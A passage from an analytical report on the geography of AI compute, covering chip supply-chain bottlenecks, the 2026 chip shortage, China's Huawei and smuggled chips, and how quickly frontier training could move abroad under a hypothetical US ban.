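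Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, repeated the exercise with nine companies, adding three European ones. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries. The US had 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Chips suited to training were present in 24 countries, up from 17 less than two years earlier, although some of the increase may come from the extra companies. In South America, four countries had GPU regions in 2023 but only Brazil was still on the list, possibly because the study no longer counted the V100, by then eight years old.

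American companies ran 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. The US itself had only 26 regions, slightly fewer than the European Union, so American companies must have run at least 61 in other countries.

None of this measures capacity for frontier training, because a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. A university or start-up could train a modest model in any of the 24 countries.

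### How concentrated compute is

The table gives the HHI for each estimate. The ranges cover every possible split among the smaller countries that keeps China in second place. Pilz and Khan's estimates appear only as ratios, because calculating an HHI also requires the rest of the world's share.

| Estimate | What it counts | US to China | HHI | Effective number of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
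| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Known clusters, by location | 5 to 1 | 5,850–5,950 | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI compute delivered since 2022, by location | 7 to 1 | 5,280–5,450 | 1.8–1.9 |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | AI chips, by owner | About 14 to 1 | At least 5,070 | At most 2.0 |
| Pilz and Khan, end of 2026 | AI compute, by location | 11 to 1 | – | – |
| Pilz and Khan, end of 2026 | AI compute, by user | 8.1 to 1 | – | – |
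| Chinese estimate | All computing capacity | 2.2 to 1 | 2,560–3,140 | 3.2–3.9 |
| Lehdonvirta and colleagues, 2023 | Cloud regions with GPUs | 0.8 to 1 | 1,320 | 7.6 |

The ownership row is a minimum because its US figure includes only the five hyperscalers. CoreWeave, SpaceXAI and other American companies also own chips, so the true ratio and index are higher.

Every estimate of AI compute that allows the calculation gives an effective number of two countries or fewer. Concentration looks moderate only in estimates that include ordinary servers or count cloud regions without regard to size. The customs estimate is the best single figure for what a territorial ban could cover. On that estimate, if China is in second place, a ban in only one of Britain, France or the UAE would cover at most a tenth of the world's AI compute.

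## Who makes the chips

AI chips are mostly made and used in different countries. In the Oxford census of 2023, cloud data centres in Taiwan offered nothing better than the old V100, although a Taiwanese company had manufactured every H100 in the world. The supply chain runs through the US, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and China, and at several stages one to three firms make nearly everything.

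### From design to server

Companies such as Nvidia design chips but don't own factories. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's designs made up about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The American companies Google, Amazon and AMD supplied most of the rest, and Huawei supplied about 6% of the chips sold in 2025. A design team could change countries about as easily as a software team, because a design is a file that the team could send to the same factory from its new location.

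The factory uses light to print the design onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. The US and several allies restrict exports of these machines. China has been trying to build its own, but Epoch AI expects no results until after 2030, so this is probably the hardest step for any country to replace.

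Fabrication turns wafers into logic dies, the silicon that does the arithmetic. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other firms' designs, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to the Center for a New American Security's report *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). A new factory, or fab, takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Even in a working fab, TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished AI chips ship.

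Estimates of Taiwan's share vary more than estimates of TSMC's. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2025), another Washington think tank, estimates that Taiwan has 92% of the capacity for the most complex logic chips. *The Global Microchip Conflict* (Harit and Budania, 2026) also puts Taiwan's share above 90%, while Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts it at 62%. TSMC has opened a plant in Arizona, but one plant cannot explain a 30-point gap, so the estimates must use different definitions of "most advanced".

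The logic dies need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that can feed them data quickly enough. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the US. The wider memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, before repeated gluts bankrupted one after another. New memory fabs cost billions of dollars and take years to build. Memory makers can switch existing lines to HBM, but HBM uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory.

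Packaging joins the logic dies to the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Nearly every major AI chip uses a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS, so most AI chips depend on TSMC for both the logic dies and the packaging. Packaging capacity has been quicker to add than fabs. According to estimates that Epoch AI uses, TSMC could package about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 two years later.

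Finally, manufacturers mount the chips in servers with ordinary processors, networking parts and cooling. Taiwanese companies such as Inventec do much of this work. Assembly needs no EUV machines and is probably the easiest step to rebuild elsewhere. Inventec and other firms are moving some production to the US. ITIF's *Internal Value Chains Remain Dependent on China* (2026) warns that many such moves leave the most valuable parts of a firm's supply chain dependent on China.

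China also supplies about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires and just over 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). In 2025, China cut off shipments of rare earths and magnets to the US. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart the shipments.

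### Why one step limits the rest

Every AI chip needs logic dies, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits how many chips the world gets. Suppose existing plants can supply logic dies for 10 million chips a year, memory for 6 million and packaging for 8 million. The world gets 6 million chips, and another logic fab would add none. If the memory makers expand to supply 9 million, packaging becomes the limit at 8 million.

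The real industry has behaved much like this. Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the limit instead. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the supply that went into chips produced in 2025.

| Component | Main suppliers | World supply | Share used by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon |
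|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About $32 billion | Over 90% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Over 90% |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates how many chips each designer made, multiplies that by the components in each chip, and compares the result with estimates of total supply. The companies publish few of these numbers, so the shares are approximate. In about 5% of the simulations for 2025, the four designers used more memory than the world produced, which is impossible. The estimates also leave out Huawei, Meta, Microsoft and some smaller designers.

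Nvidia uses most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its share rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's study of Huawei assumes a share of only 52% for 2026. Google and other rivals may be gaining that fast, but such a large drop in a year makes at least one of the figures look doubtful.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was scarcer than advanced logic in 2025, even though HBM has three suppliers and TSMC has almost no competition in advanced logic. AI companies could get more advanced logic by outbidding makers of phones, laptops and networking equipment, but they had already bought nearly all the HBM. A shortage can therefore begin at any step of production, but it lasts longest where few firms can add capacity, because buyers have to wait for those firms to build.

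TSMC and the major memory makers have been cautious about expanding. They spent less on new plants in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, according to CNAS, partly because they had overbuilt after the pandemic and lost money. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real.

### The shortage of 2026

In 2024 and 2025, electricity was the most common limit on building AI data centres. By May 2026, CNAS considered chip production the main limit, meaning that more power or buildings would no longer have added much computing capacity. The limit varied by company, and Microsoft was still mainly worried about energy in late 2025.

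Wei said in November 2025 that TSMC's advanced capacity was "not enough, not enough, still not enough", and that customers wanted about three times what it could make. Suppliers have an interest in overstating demand, but prices support his claim. In spring 2026, renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, even though newer chips were far better. Some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose more than 600% in 2025.

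TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, which make the newest AI chips, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late that year they have run at close to 100%, and sometimes above it, because TSMC has postponed maintenance. The company has sold its capacity for the next process, 2 nanometres, through 2028. Nvidia and Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs with TSMC, reportedly asked for more production and did not get it. Analysts cut their forecast for Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million, apparently because of packaging constraints.

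Wei told investors in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027, while SK Hynix's chief executive said the memory shortage could last until 2030. Some large customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

Despite the shortage, the chip industry is adding far more capacity each year than the year before. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total.

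### Factories in the US and a crisis over Taiwan

In 2022, the US had no capacity to make the most complex logic chips. TSMC's first Arizona fab now makes 4-nanometre chips, and the company plans five more there as part of a $165 billion investment. CNAS reported in May 2026 that customers had booked all the output of the planned fourth fab before construction had begun. If companies carry out all the investments they have announced, the US could make nearly 30% of the world's most advanced chips by 2032, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025).

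Making chips in Arizona would reduce American dependence on Taiwan less than it seems. The first Arizona fab makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use a 4-nanometre process, but Nvidia's newer Rubin chips use 3 nanometres. The US also has less than 3% of the world's capacity for assembling, testing and packaging chips, so dies made in Arizona may have to go abroad for packaging before they can run in an American data centre. In January 2026, 94% of American GPU imports still came from Taiwan, according to the economics consultancy Chmura.

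Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the US and China over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global output. China's economy would shrink by 11% and America's by 6.6%. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the US to disruptions in semiconductor supply. It used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to trace chips through the economy and model both a Taiwan shock and a decoupling of supply chains. China's huge electronics industry, which needs chips to build phones and computers, probably explains much of the difference.

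Both estimates cover the whole economy. For AI chips alone, the US probably has more to lose, because its companies buy almost all of their new chips from TSMC while Huawei now relies more on Chinese fabs. A blockade of Taiwan could leave China as one of the few countries still adding much AI compute. But the US would keep its existing clusters, which will probably total around 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. This assumes that the world stock was about 22 million at the end of 2025, has since grown 2.5-fold, and is 72% American. Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. At that rate, China would need many years to catch up.

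### China's partly separate chain

Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the top of Epoch AI's range, Huawei reaches 6%. In the third quarter alone, Google's TPUs added more than twice as much computing power as Huawei's estimated total for 2026.

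SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's logic dies, cannot buy EUV machines. It can print fine patterns by exposing each wafer several times with older equipment, but this is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits only about half as many transistors per unit area as TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting far more chips into one system, and Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive.

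Memory limits Huawei's output more than logic does. Epoch AI broke down the expected 1.5 million chips by the memory they use:

- 750,000 use a slower, cheaper kind of memory and are best at the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt.
- 430,000 use foreign HBM, which Huawei stockpiled before the US restricted sales in December 2024 or obtained by smuggling in 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
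- 80,000 use other smuggled HBM.

Only about one in six Huawei chips contains Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output of computing power could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. CXMT, China's main memory maker, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and may reach 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia's lead in usable HBM would fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia is also getting more computing power out of each gigabyte of memory, and its lead there would grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Nvidia's combined lead would be about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

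China's AI chip supply chain has not been fully independent. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US controls. Software is another weakness. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

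McGuire, who opposes loosening US export controls, also puts Huawei's output below 5% of Nvidia's. But estimates of China's chip production have risen quickly. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. McGuire used 800,000 as a deliberately extreme assumption, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei alone made that many. Western analysts may be underestimating Huawei again, although their estimates would have to be several times too low to change the overall picture.

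*Escape Velocity*, by the technology research firm Futurum, is more optimistic about China. It forecasts that China will stop depending on foreign suppliers for AI processors in 2027 or 2028, and for the newest generation of HBM by 2028. The forecast is based partly on Huawei's revenue from AI chips, which rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. At around $20,000 a chip, the latest figure would mean about 240,000 chips in the quarter, which fits Epoch AI's figure for the year. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how fast China can expand from here.

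Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called China "nanoseconds behind" the US. He also wanted to sell chips to China, and those sales are easier to defend if China will soon have equally good chips anyway.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the consultancy Rhodium Group in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms. With US controls strictly enforced, the American total in 2030 would be 17 times the Chinese total if Chinese chip production grew slowly and 5 times if it grew quickly. Under looser controls, it would be 5 times or 3 times the Chinese total, respectively.

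A US rule from late 2026 tightened Chinese chip designers' access to foreign fabs and closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American compute in overseas data centres. This makes Huawei more important to Chinese developers. If a single developer had all of Huawei's 2026 output, it would have about half as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But several Chinese companies have to share that output, and half of the chips are not well suited to training.

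### Smuggled chips

China also gets some Nvidia chips illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about three-quarters of what Huawei will make in 2026.

Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China, one based on chips leaving the legal market and one based on sales to Chinese buyers. For the first, it added up public allegations of missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It guessed that these cases represent about a quarter of all smuggling, but the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. After also allowing for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, it arrived at a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of Chinese resellers by the number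 of chips each one handles, which gave about 700,000.

The two results are close but not fully independent, because some of the same cases contribute to both. The demand-side estimate also relies heavily on an earlier one by CNAS researchers. The analyst Aqib Zakaria, writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, built on the same CNAS work and arrived at 452,000.

### Who gets the next chips

The US built most of the world's AI clusters without making advanced chips, so a country does not need fabs to host frontier training. If the US restricted training, a developer could in principle set up in the Emirates or France and keep buying from the same suppliers. But those suppliers are short of capacity, so the new host would have to wait in line with other buyers. If it built its own fab instead, constructing the building would take two to four years, and it would have to compete for ASML's machines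 and still need HBM from one of three companies.

Existing customers have a much better position in the queue. A large American company could ask its suppliers to send chips it had already ordered to a site abroad, unless the US government refused to license the exports. A restriction could also free up capacity for other buyers. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty held up Nvidia's sales of its H200 chip to China, the company switched the TSMC capacity to Rubin chips that OpenAI, Google and others had already ordered. If American companies cancelled orders because they could no longer train large models, foreign buyers could get chips sooner. Rules that still let American companies use their chips to serve customers would free up much less capacity, because those companies would still want most of the chips.

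## How quickly training could shift to computers in another country

If a country banned frontier training, a developer there could rent computers already running abroad, ship its existing machines out, or build a new data centre in a country that still allowed it. The wait depends mostly on how much computing power the developer needs. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI estimates that renting up to $30 million worth of GPUs is almost immediate, buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and building a very large data centre with its power plant, for $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three years. Frontier developers now need data centres of that largest size.

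### Renting computers that already run abroad

Most of the world's AI compute is not used for frontier AI. Epoch AI's median estimates are that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, or about 6.1 million in total. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million, but customers need time to install them. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI assumes that installation takes three months, which would mean about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of that compute. If installation took six months, their share would be about half.

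The rest of the compute runs recommendation systems, image and audio models, smaller developers' projects and models that anyone can download. A frontier developer with enough money could outbid some of those customers, but there will be fewer of them to outbid each year. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grew a third faster than the total, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

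Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity each by the end of 2026. For comparison, *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) lists 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented data-centre capacity worldwide in 2024, of which only 4.6 gigawatts were outside the US, including in China.

Five gigawatts would power about 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, it would reach about 7 million. At roughly 2.5 H100s to one B300, these estimates equal 1.8 to 2.8 million B300-equivalents. Five million H100-equivalents is a fair round number for one frontier programme.

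Foreign supply has grown too. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the world's stock of AI compute is growing two- to threefold a year. If it grows about 2.7-fold in 2026, it will reach about 55 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and the 18% outside the US and China will be about 10 million. Many of those chips will not be for rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or 45%, could be rented, after excluding China's chips, companies without a cloud business and compute set aside for American frontier developers. If the same share applies abroad, cloud providers there will have about 4.5 million to rent out. The rentable share abroad could be higher, because American frontier developers probably reserve less compute there than at home.

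A developer that moved its whole programme would need more than the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that are rentable abroad. Moving only its research, which uses about half of its compute, would take more than half of them. Other customers already use most of these chips, although the market loosened late in the year. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of rentable servers in November. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed. If a tenth of the rentable chips abroad were idle, that would be 450,000 H100-equivalents.

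That would be enough for a single large run. At rated speed, 450,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training computation in about a week, or perhaps three weeks in practice. But Grok 4 is about a year and a half old. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, a run starting now would be about ten times bigger and would take the same chips more than half a year.

The idle chips would also be scattered. The clusters abroad that analysts can identify are small by American standards. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists 13,800 chips at Mistral's site in France, 10,000 at Deutsche Telekom's in Munich, 4,000 each at SoftBank in Japan and Naver in South Korea, and 8,192 H100s at an Indian operator. Mistral's cluster is probably equivalent to about 35,000 H100s, and would take almost three months to complete the Grok 4 training run at rated speed, or about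 eight in practice. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) found in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana. However, cloud companies do not publish the size of their private clusters, and Chinese developers rent some in Southeast Asia that may be much larger than the European ones.

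American companies own many of the foreign data centres that rent out chips. If a US ban covered those data centres, and if American companies' share of rentable chips abroad matches their 56% share of foreign AI data-centre projects by value, only about 2 million H100-equivalents would remain available to rent. The US government has already used its control over chips against foreign renters, in the late-2026 rule on Chinese developers' rentals.

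### Training one model at several sites

A developer might try to pool several small foreign clusters for one training run. Whether that works depends on how much data the chips have to exchange.

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so developers split the weights of each copy across a group of chips. The chips exchange partial results many times while processing a single batch of text. If each exchange took even a few thousandths of a second longer, the chips would spend most of their time waiting, so the whole group has to stay in one building.

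A training run uses many such groups at once, each processing different text and calculating how it would change the weights. Before the next step, the groups average their proposed changes to keep every copy of the model identical. They exchange this data only once per step, so it can travel much further.

Suppose that two sites train a model with a trillion weights, and that each step takes ten seconds. At two bytes per weight, each site has to send the other 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, at every step. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers 6,000 kilometres in about 0.03 seconds, so the distance hardly matters. A connection that carries 4 trillion bits a second would take four seconds to move the data, so each step would take 14 seconds and the sites would run at about 70% of full speed. With a connection ten times faster, they would run at 96%.

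The developer can also send less data by compressing the shifts, or by letting each site run 100 steps on its own before averaging, so that the four-second exchange adds almost no time per step. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the averaged model usually learns less from the same amount of text. The drift gets worse with more sites and longer gaps. The slowest site also holds up the others, and a breakdown at one can stall the whole run.

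Other parts of the work are easier to spread across locations. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, many copies of the model attempt tasks separately and send back little more than text and scores. Experiments are separate jobs, so a developer can run each one wherever computers are available.

American companies are preparing for runs too large for any one campus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts if power use keeps growing at its current rate. New power supplies in the US and connections between data centres in different regions will probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. A developer that rented foreign clusters from several competing providers would have to arrange those connections itself, which could take months. Any part of the run it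 kept on American chips would still fall under a US ban.

### Shipping installed machines

Servers and networking equipment account for 70–80% of the cost of building an AI data centre, according to the two breakdowns that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use. Workers can disconnect this equipment, load it onto cargo planes and install it in another country. The building, cooling plant, substation and grid connection stay behind. They cost much less but take longer to replace. Buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and sometimes as long as five.

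Shipping therefore helps only if someone abroad has an empty hall with enough power and the right cooling. Such halls may exist, since chips were scarcer than electricity for many companies in 2026, but their owners have usually ordered chips to fill them. Once a hall is ready, installation is fairly quick. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it started earning money from hardware about three months after receiving it, and later that year said this took only weeks. Epoch AI allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network.

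OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so the owners would have to agree to dismantle a working data centre before those chips could be moved abroad. A cloud company with other customers at home has little reason to do that. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own their machines and could decide for themselves. All of them would also need to comply with US export rules, which apply to used chips as well as new ones. Those rules have varied by destination, and the government could extend them to more countries if it saw companies moving their chips abroad.

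### Building a new data centre

A developer can place a new training cluster almost anywhere with enough electricity. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI explains that distance from users matters little, because a model takes far longer to process a request than the data takes to cross the world. The main constraint is time to power, the time from the decision to build until the data centre is powered and running.

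Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. They added up twelve years of revenue and costs, with new chips every four years, plus the estimated value of the business afterwards, and discounted future money at 6% a year. In the model, a US site is worth about $10 billion, and the table shows how much value it would lose from various setbacks.

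| Setback for a 100-megawatt US site | Value lost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | 877 |
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
| Hot instead of cool climate | 60 |

Discounting explains most of the cost of delay. If $10 billion arrives a year late, it loses almost $570 million at a 6% discount rate, close to the model's $543 million. Electricity matters less because US data centres generally spend under 10% of their annual revenue on it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also point out that a developer with earlier access to compute can build better models, attract more customers and use the money to get further ahead. The model does not seem to include this effect, so a frontier developer would probably lose more than the estimate.

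*The economics behind data center growth* (2025), by the consultancy CRA, estimates that a hyperscaler would pay almost 25% more for energy to get it a year sooner, whereas the Carnegie result implies that it would pay at least double. CRA assumed a capital cost of about $12 million per megawatt, which is close to the price of a data centre without AI chips, and a cheaper site has less revenue to lose by opening late.

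Both estimates apply to a company choosing between places where it may legally build. A developer that could not train at home would compare the foreign site with not training at all, and a loss of 5 or 10% of the site's value would hardly discourage it. It would worry more about falling a year or two behind competitors who could still train.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center takes 22 months to go from project approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the US, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, with most other countries between two and three years. They have only moderate-to-low confidence in the figures for countries other than the US. The estimates exclude the time a developer needs to get its main permits and a plan for power, and they end when the first part of the site starts running. They assume it takes another year until all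 100 megawatts are in use.

The ranking of the ten countries by value follows these times closely. The UAE is first, and a site there is worth 3.5% more than the same site in the US, which is second. Finland and Canada come next, then India, and Germany is last. A one-year delay would drop the US to fifth, while a nine-month speed-up would put it first. Building a year faster would move India from fifth to second.

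The war in Iran could instead make the UAE a less valuable place to build. With a six-month delay, higher shipping costs and war insurance, an Emirati site would be worth about 1.7% less than an American one. In a longer war, it would be worth 7.8% less, and the UAE would fall to sixth. Iran's military has publicly threatened the Stargate data centre that OpenAI and its partners are building in the UAE.

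Small differences in value between sites probably matter less than demand. In the model, 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to a site's value, more than twice the UAE's advantage. The ranking also assumes that adding a data centre does not affect the others. If a US restriction sent dozens of projects abroad at once, they would compete for the same grid connections, transformers and engineers, and the waits in Finland or the UAE would get longer.

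Many developers shorten the wait by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 18 months to first operation for an American site with its own turbines and 30 months for one that waits for the grid. Their 24-month figure is the average of the two. But large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold its output through 2028. On-site generation also works best up to a few hundred megawatts, so a gigawatt campus eventually needs a grid connection.

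Grid queues explain why other estimates are more pessimistic. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites an average wait for power of four years in the US, although the building takes only 18 to 24 months. The Carnegie figure is lower because it assumes a favourable state such as Texas and includes sites with their own turbines. Connecting a new data centre to the grid can take up to seven years in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands, but under three in Malaysia or Italy.

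The largest American sites have been built faster than these averages suggest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the biggest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Gigawatt-scale sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Once a site has its first buildings and power, it can expand quickly. The first campus to reach a gigawatt completed 500 megawatts in June 2025 and passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

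The record for sites abroad is thinner, and much of it consists of forecasts.

| Site | Size | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas, first phase | 147 megawatts | 13 months | Running |
| Colt, Mumbai | 100 megawatts | 6 years from buying the land | Running |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 1.4 gigawatts | About 2.5 years | Forecast for January 2028 |
| Northumberland, England | 720 megawatts | 9 years | Forecast for 2036, first operation in 2030 |

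Chips for most of the planned foreign sites have yet to arrive. Air Street Press counted about 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell chips in operation worldwide by July 2026, under 5% of the total in its list of projects. About 80% of that total had only been announced, including up to 600,000 chips for Humain in Saudi Arabia and 100,000 for Stargate Norway. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its AI "gigafactories" in June 2025, and a year later nobody had started building one.

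### Replacing a one-gigawatt cluster

Suppose the US bans frontier training on 1 January 2027 but lets a developer leave, and the developer wants to replace a one-gigawatt American cluster abroad. The cluster uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, and cooling and other overheads take about 13% of its power. Each chip needs roughly 2,090 watts, including the rest of the server and the networking, so the remaining 870 megawatts can run about 416,000 chips, or just over 1 million H100-equivalents. An empty building with power costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt, according to Cleanview. If that is a quarter of the total, the whole site costs about $40 billion, including $30 billion for servers and networking.

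To move by renting, the developer would need almost a quarter of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that landlords outside the US and China have for rent. If leases last four years and expire evenly, leases on about 1.1 million will end each year, and the developer would have to win nearly all of that capacity to finish within a year. New supply would make this easier. If the stock in these countries grows 2.5-fold in 2027, it will increase by about 15 million, of which perhaps 7 million will be for rent. The developer would need about a sixth of that. If it were willing to pay more than other customers, it could probably assemble the capacity in six to twelve months, but the capacity would be spread across many sites.

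At the rental prices that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use, 100 megawatts of computing capacity rent for nearly $200 million a month, so a gigawatt would cost about $24 billion a year. A tenant in a hurry could pay much more. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2 and for Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

Shipping the cluster would mean moving about 5,800 racks of 72 chips each. At around 1.4 tonnes per rack, the load is about 8,000 tonnes, or roughly 75 flights by large cargo planes. The flights would take a few weeks and cost very little compared with the machines. Taking the cluster apart, reinstalling it and testing it would probably take three to five months, and at $2 billion a month the developer would lose $6 billion to $10 billion worth of computing.

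All of this assumes that an empty one-gigawatt hall already exists abroad. If the developer has to build one, it would do better to keep the chips in the US until the hall is ready and use them to serve customers, if the ban allows that. By then the chips would be more than halfway through the four-year life that the Carnegie model assumes, and buying new ones might be better.

A developer that decided to build a one-gigawatt data centre in the UAE could expect it to be running about two and a half years later, if the project matched the forecast for Stargate UAE. In Britain or Germany, building would probably take four years or more. The site would cost about $40 billion, or nearly $50 billion if the developer also had to build gas plants on the scale of those at Abilene. The developer would also have to wait for new chips or redirect ones it had already ordered. According to Epoch AI, the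 record for the computing power of a single data centre has doubled every seven months. If that continued for two and a half years, the largest site would have about 20 times as much computing power as today's record, and a one-gigawatt site full of 2026 chips would be far from the frontier.

| Route | Time | Cost | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 6–12 months | About $24 billion a year | No known foreign site is large enough, and many landlords are American |
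| Ship | 3–5 months with an empty hall, otherwise as long as building | $6–10 billion in lost computing, plus the hall | The chips' owner or the US government refuses, or no hall exists |
| Build | About 2.5 years in the UAE, 4 or more in Britain or Germany | $40–50 billion | Power, transformers and the queue for chips |

A developer would probably combine these routes, renting whatever computing capacity it could find for experiments while it built a larger site. It would save the most time if it or a partner had started building abroad before the ban. The first phase of Stargate UAE could be running a year after this imaginary ban, or by autumn 2027 in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' optimistic case. With the same chips as in the example, that phase would hold the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, under a third of what a leading developer probably uses now. An American company would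 supply the chips and would need US government permission to export them.

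## Where leading researchers work and how often they move

A developer that found a cluster abroad would still need people who know how to train a frontier model on it. People can travel much faster than anyone can build a data centre. The US also has a far smaller share of the world's leading researchers than of the world's AI chips. But established researchers rarely leave the US in an ordinary year.

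### Counting leading researchers

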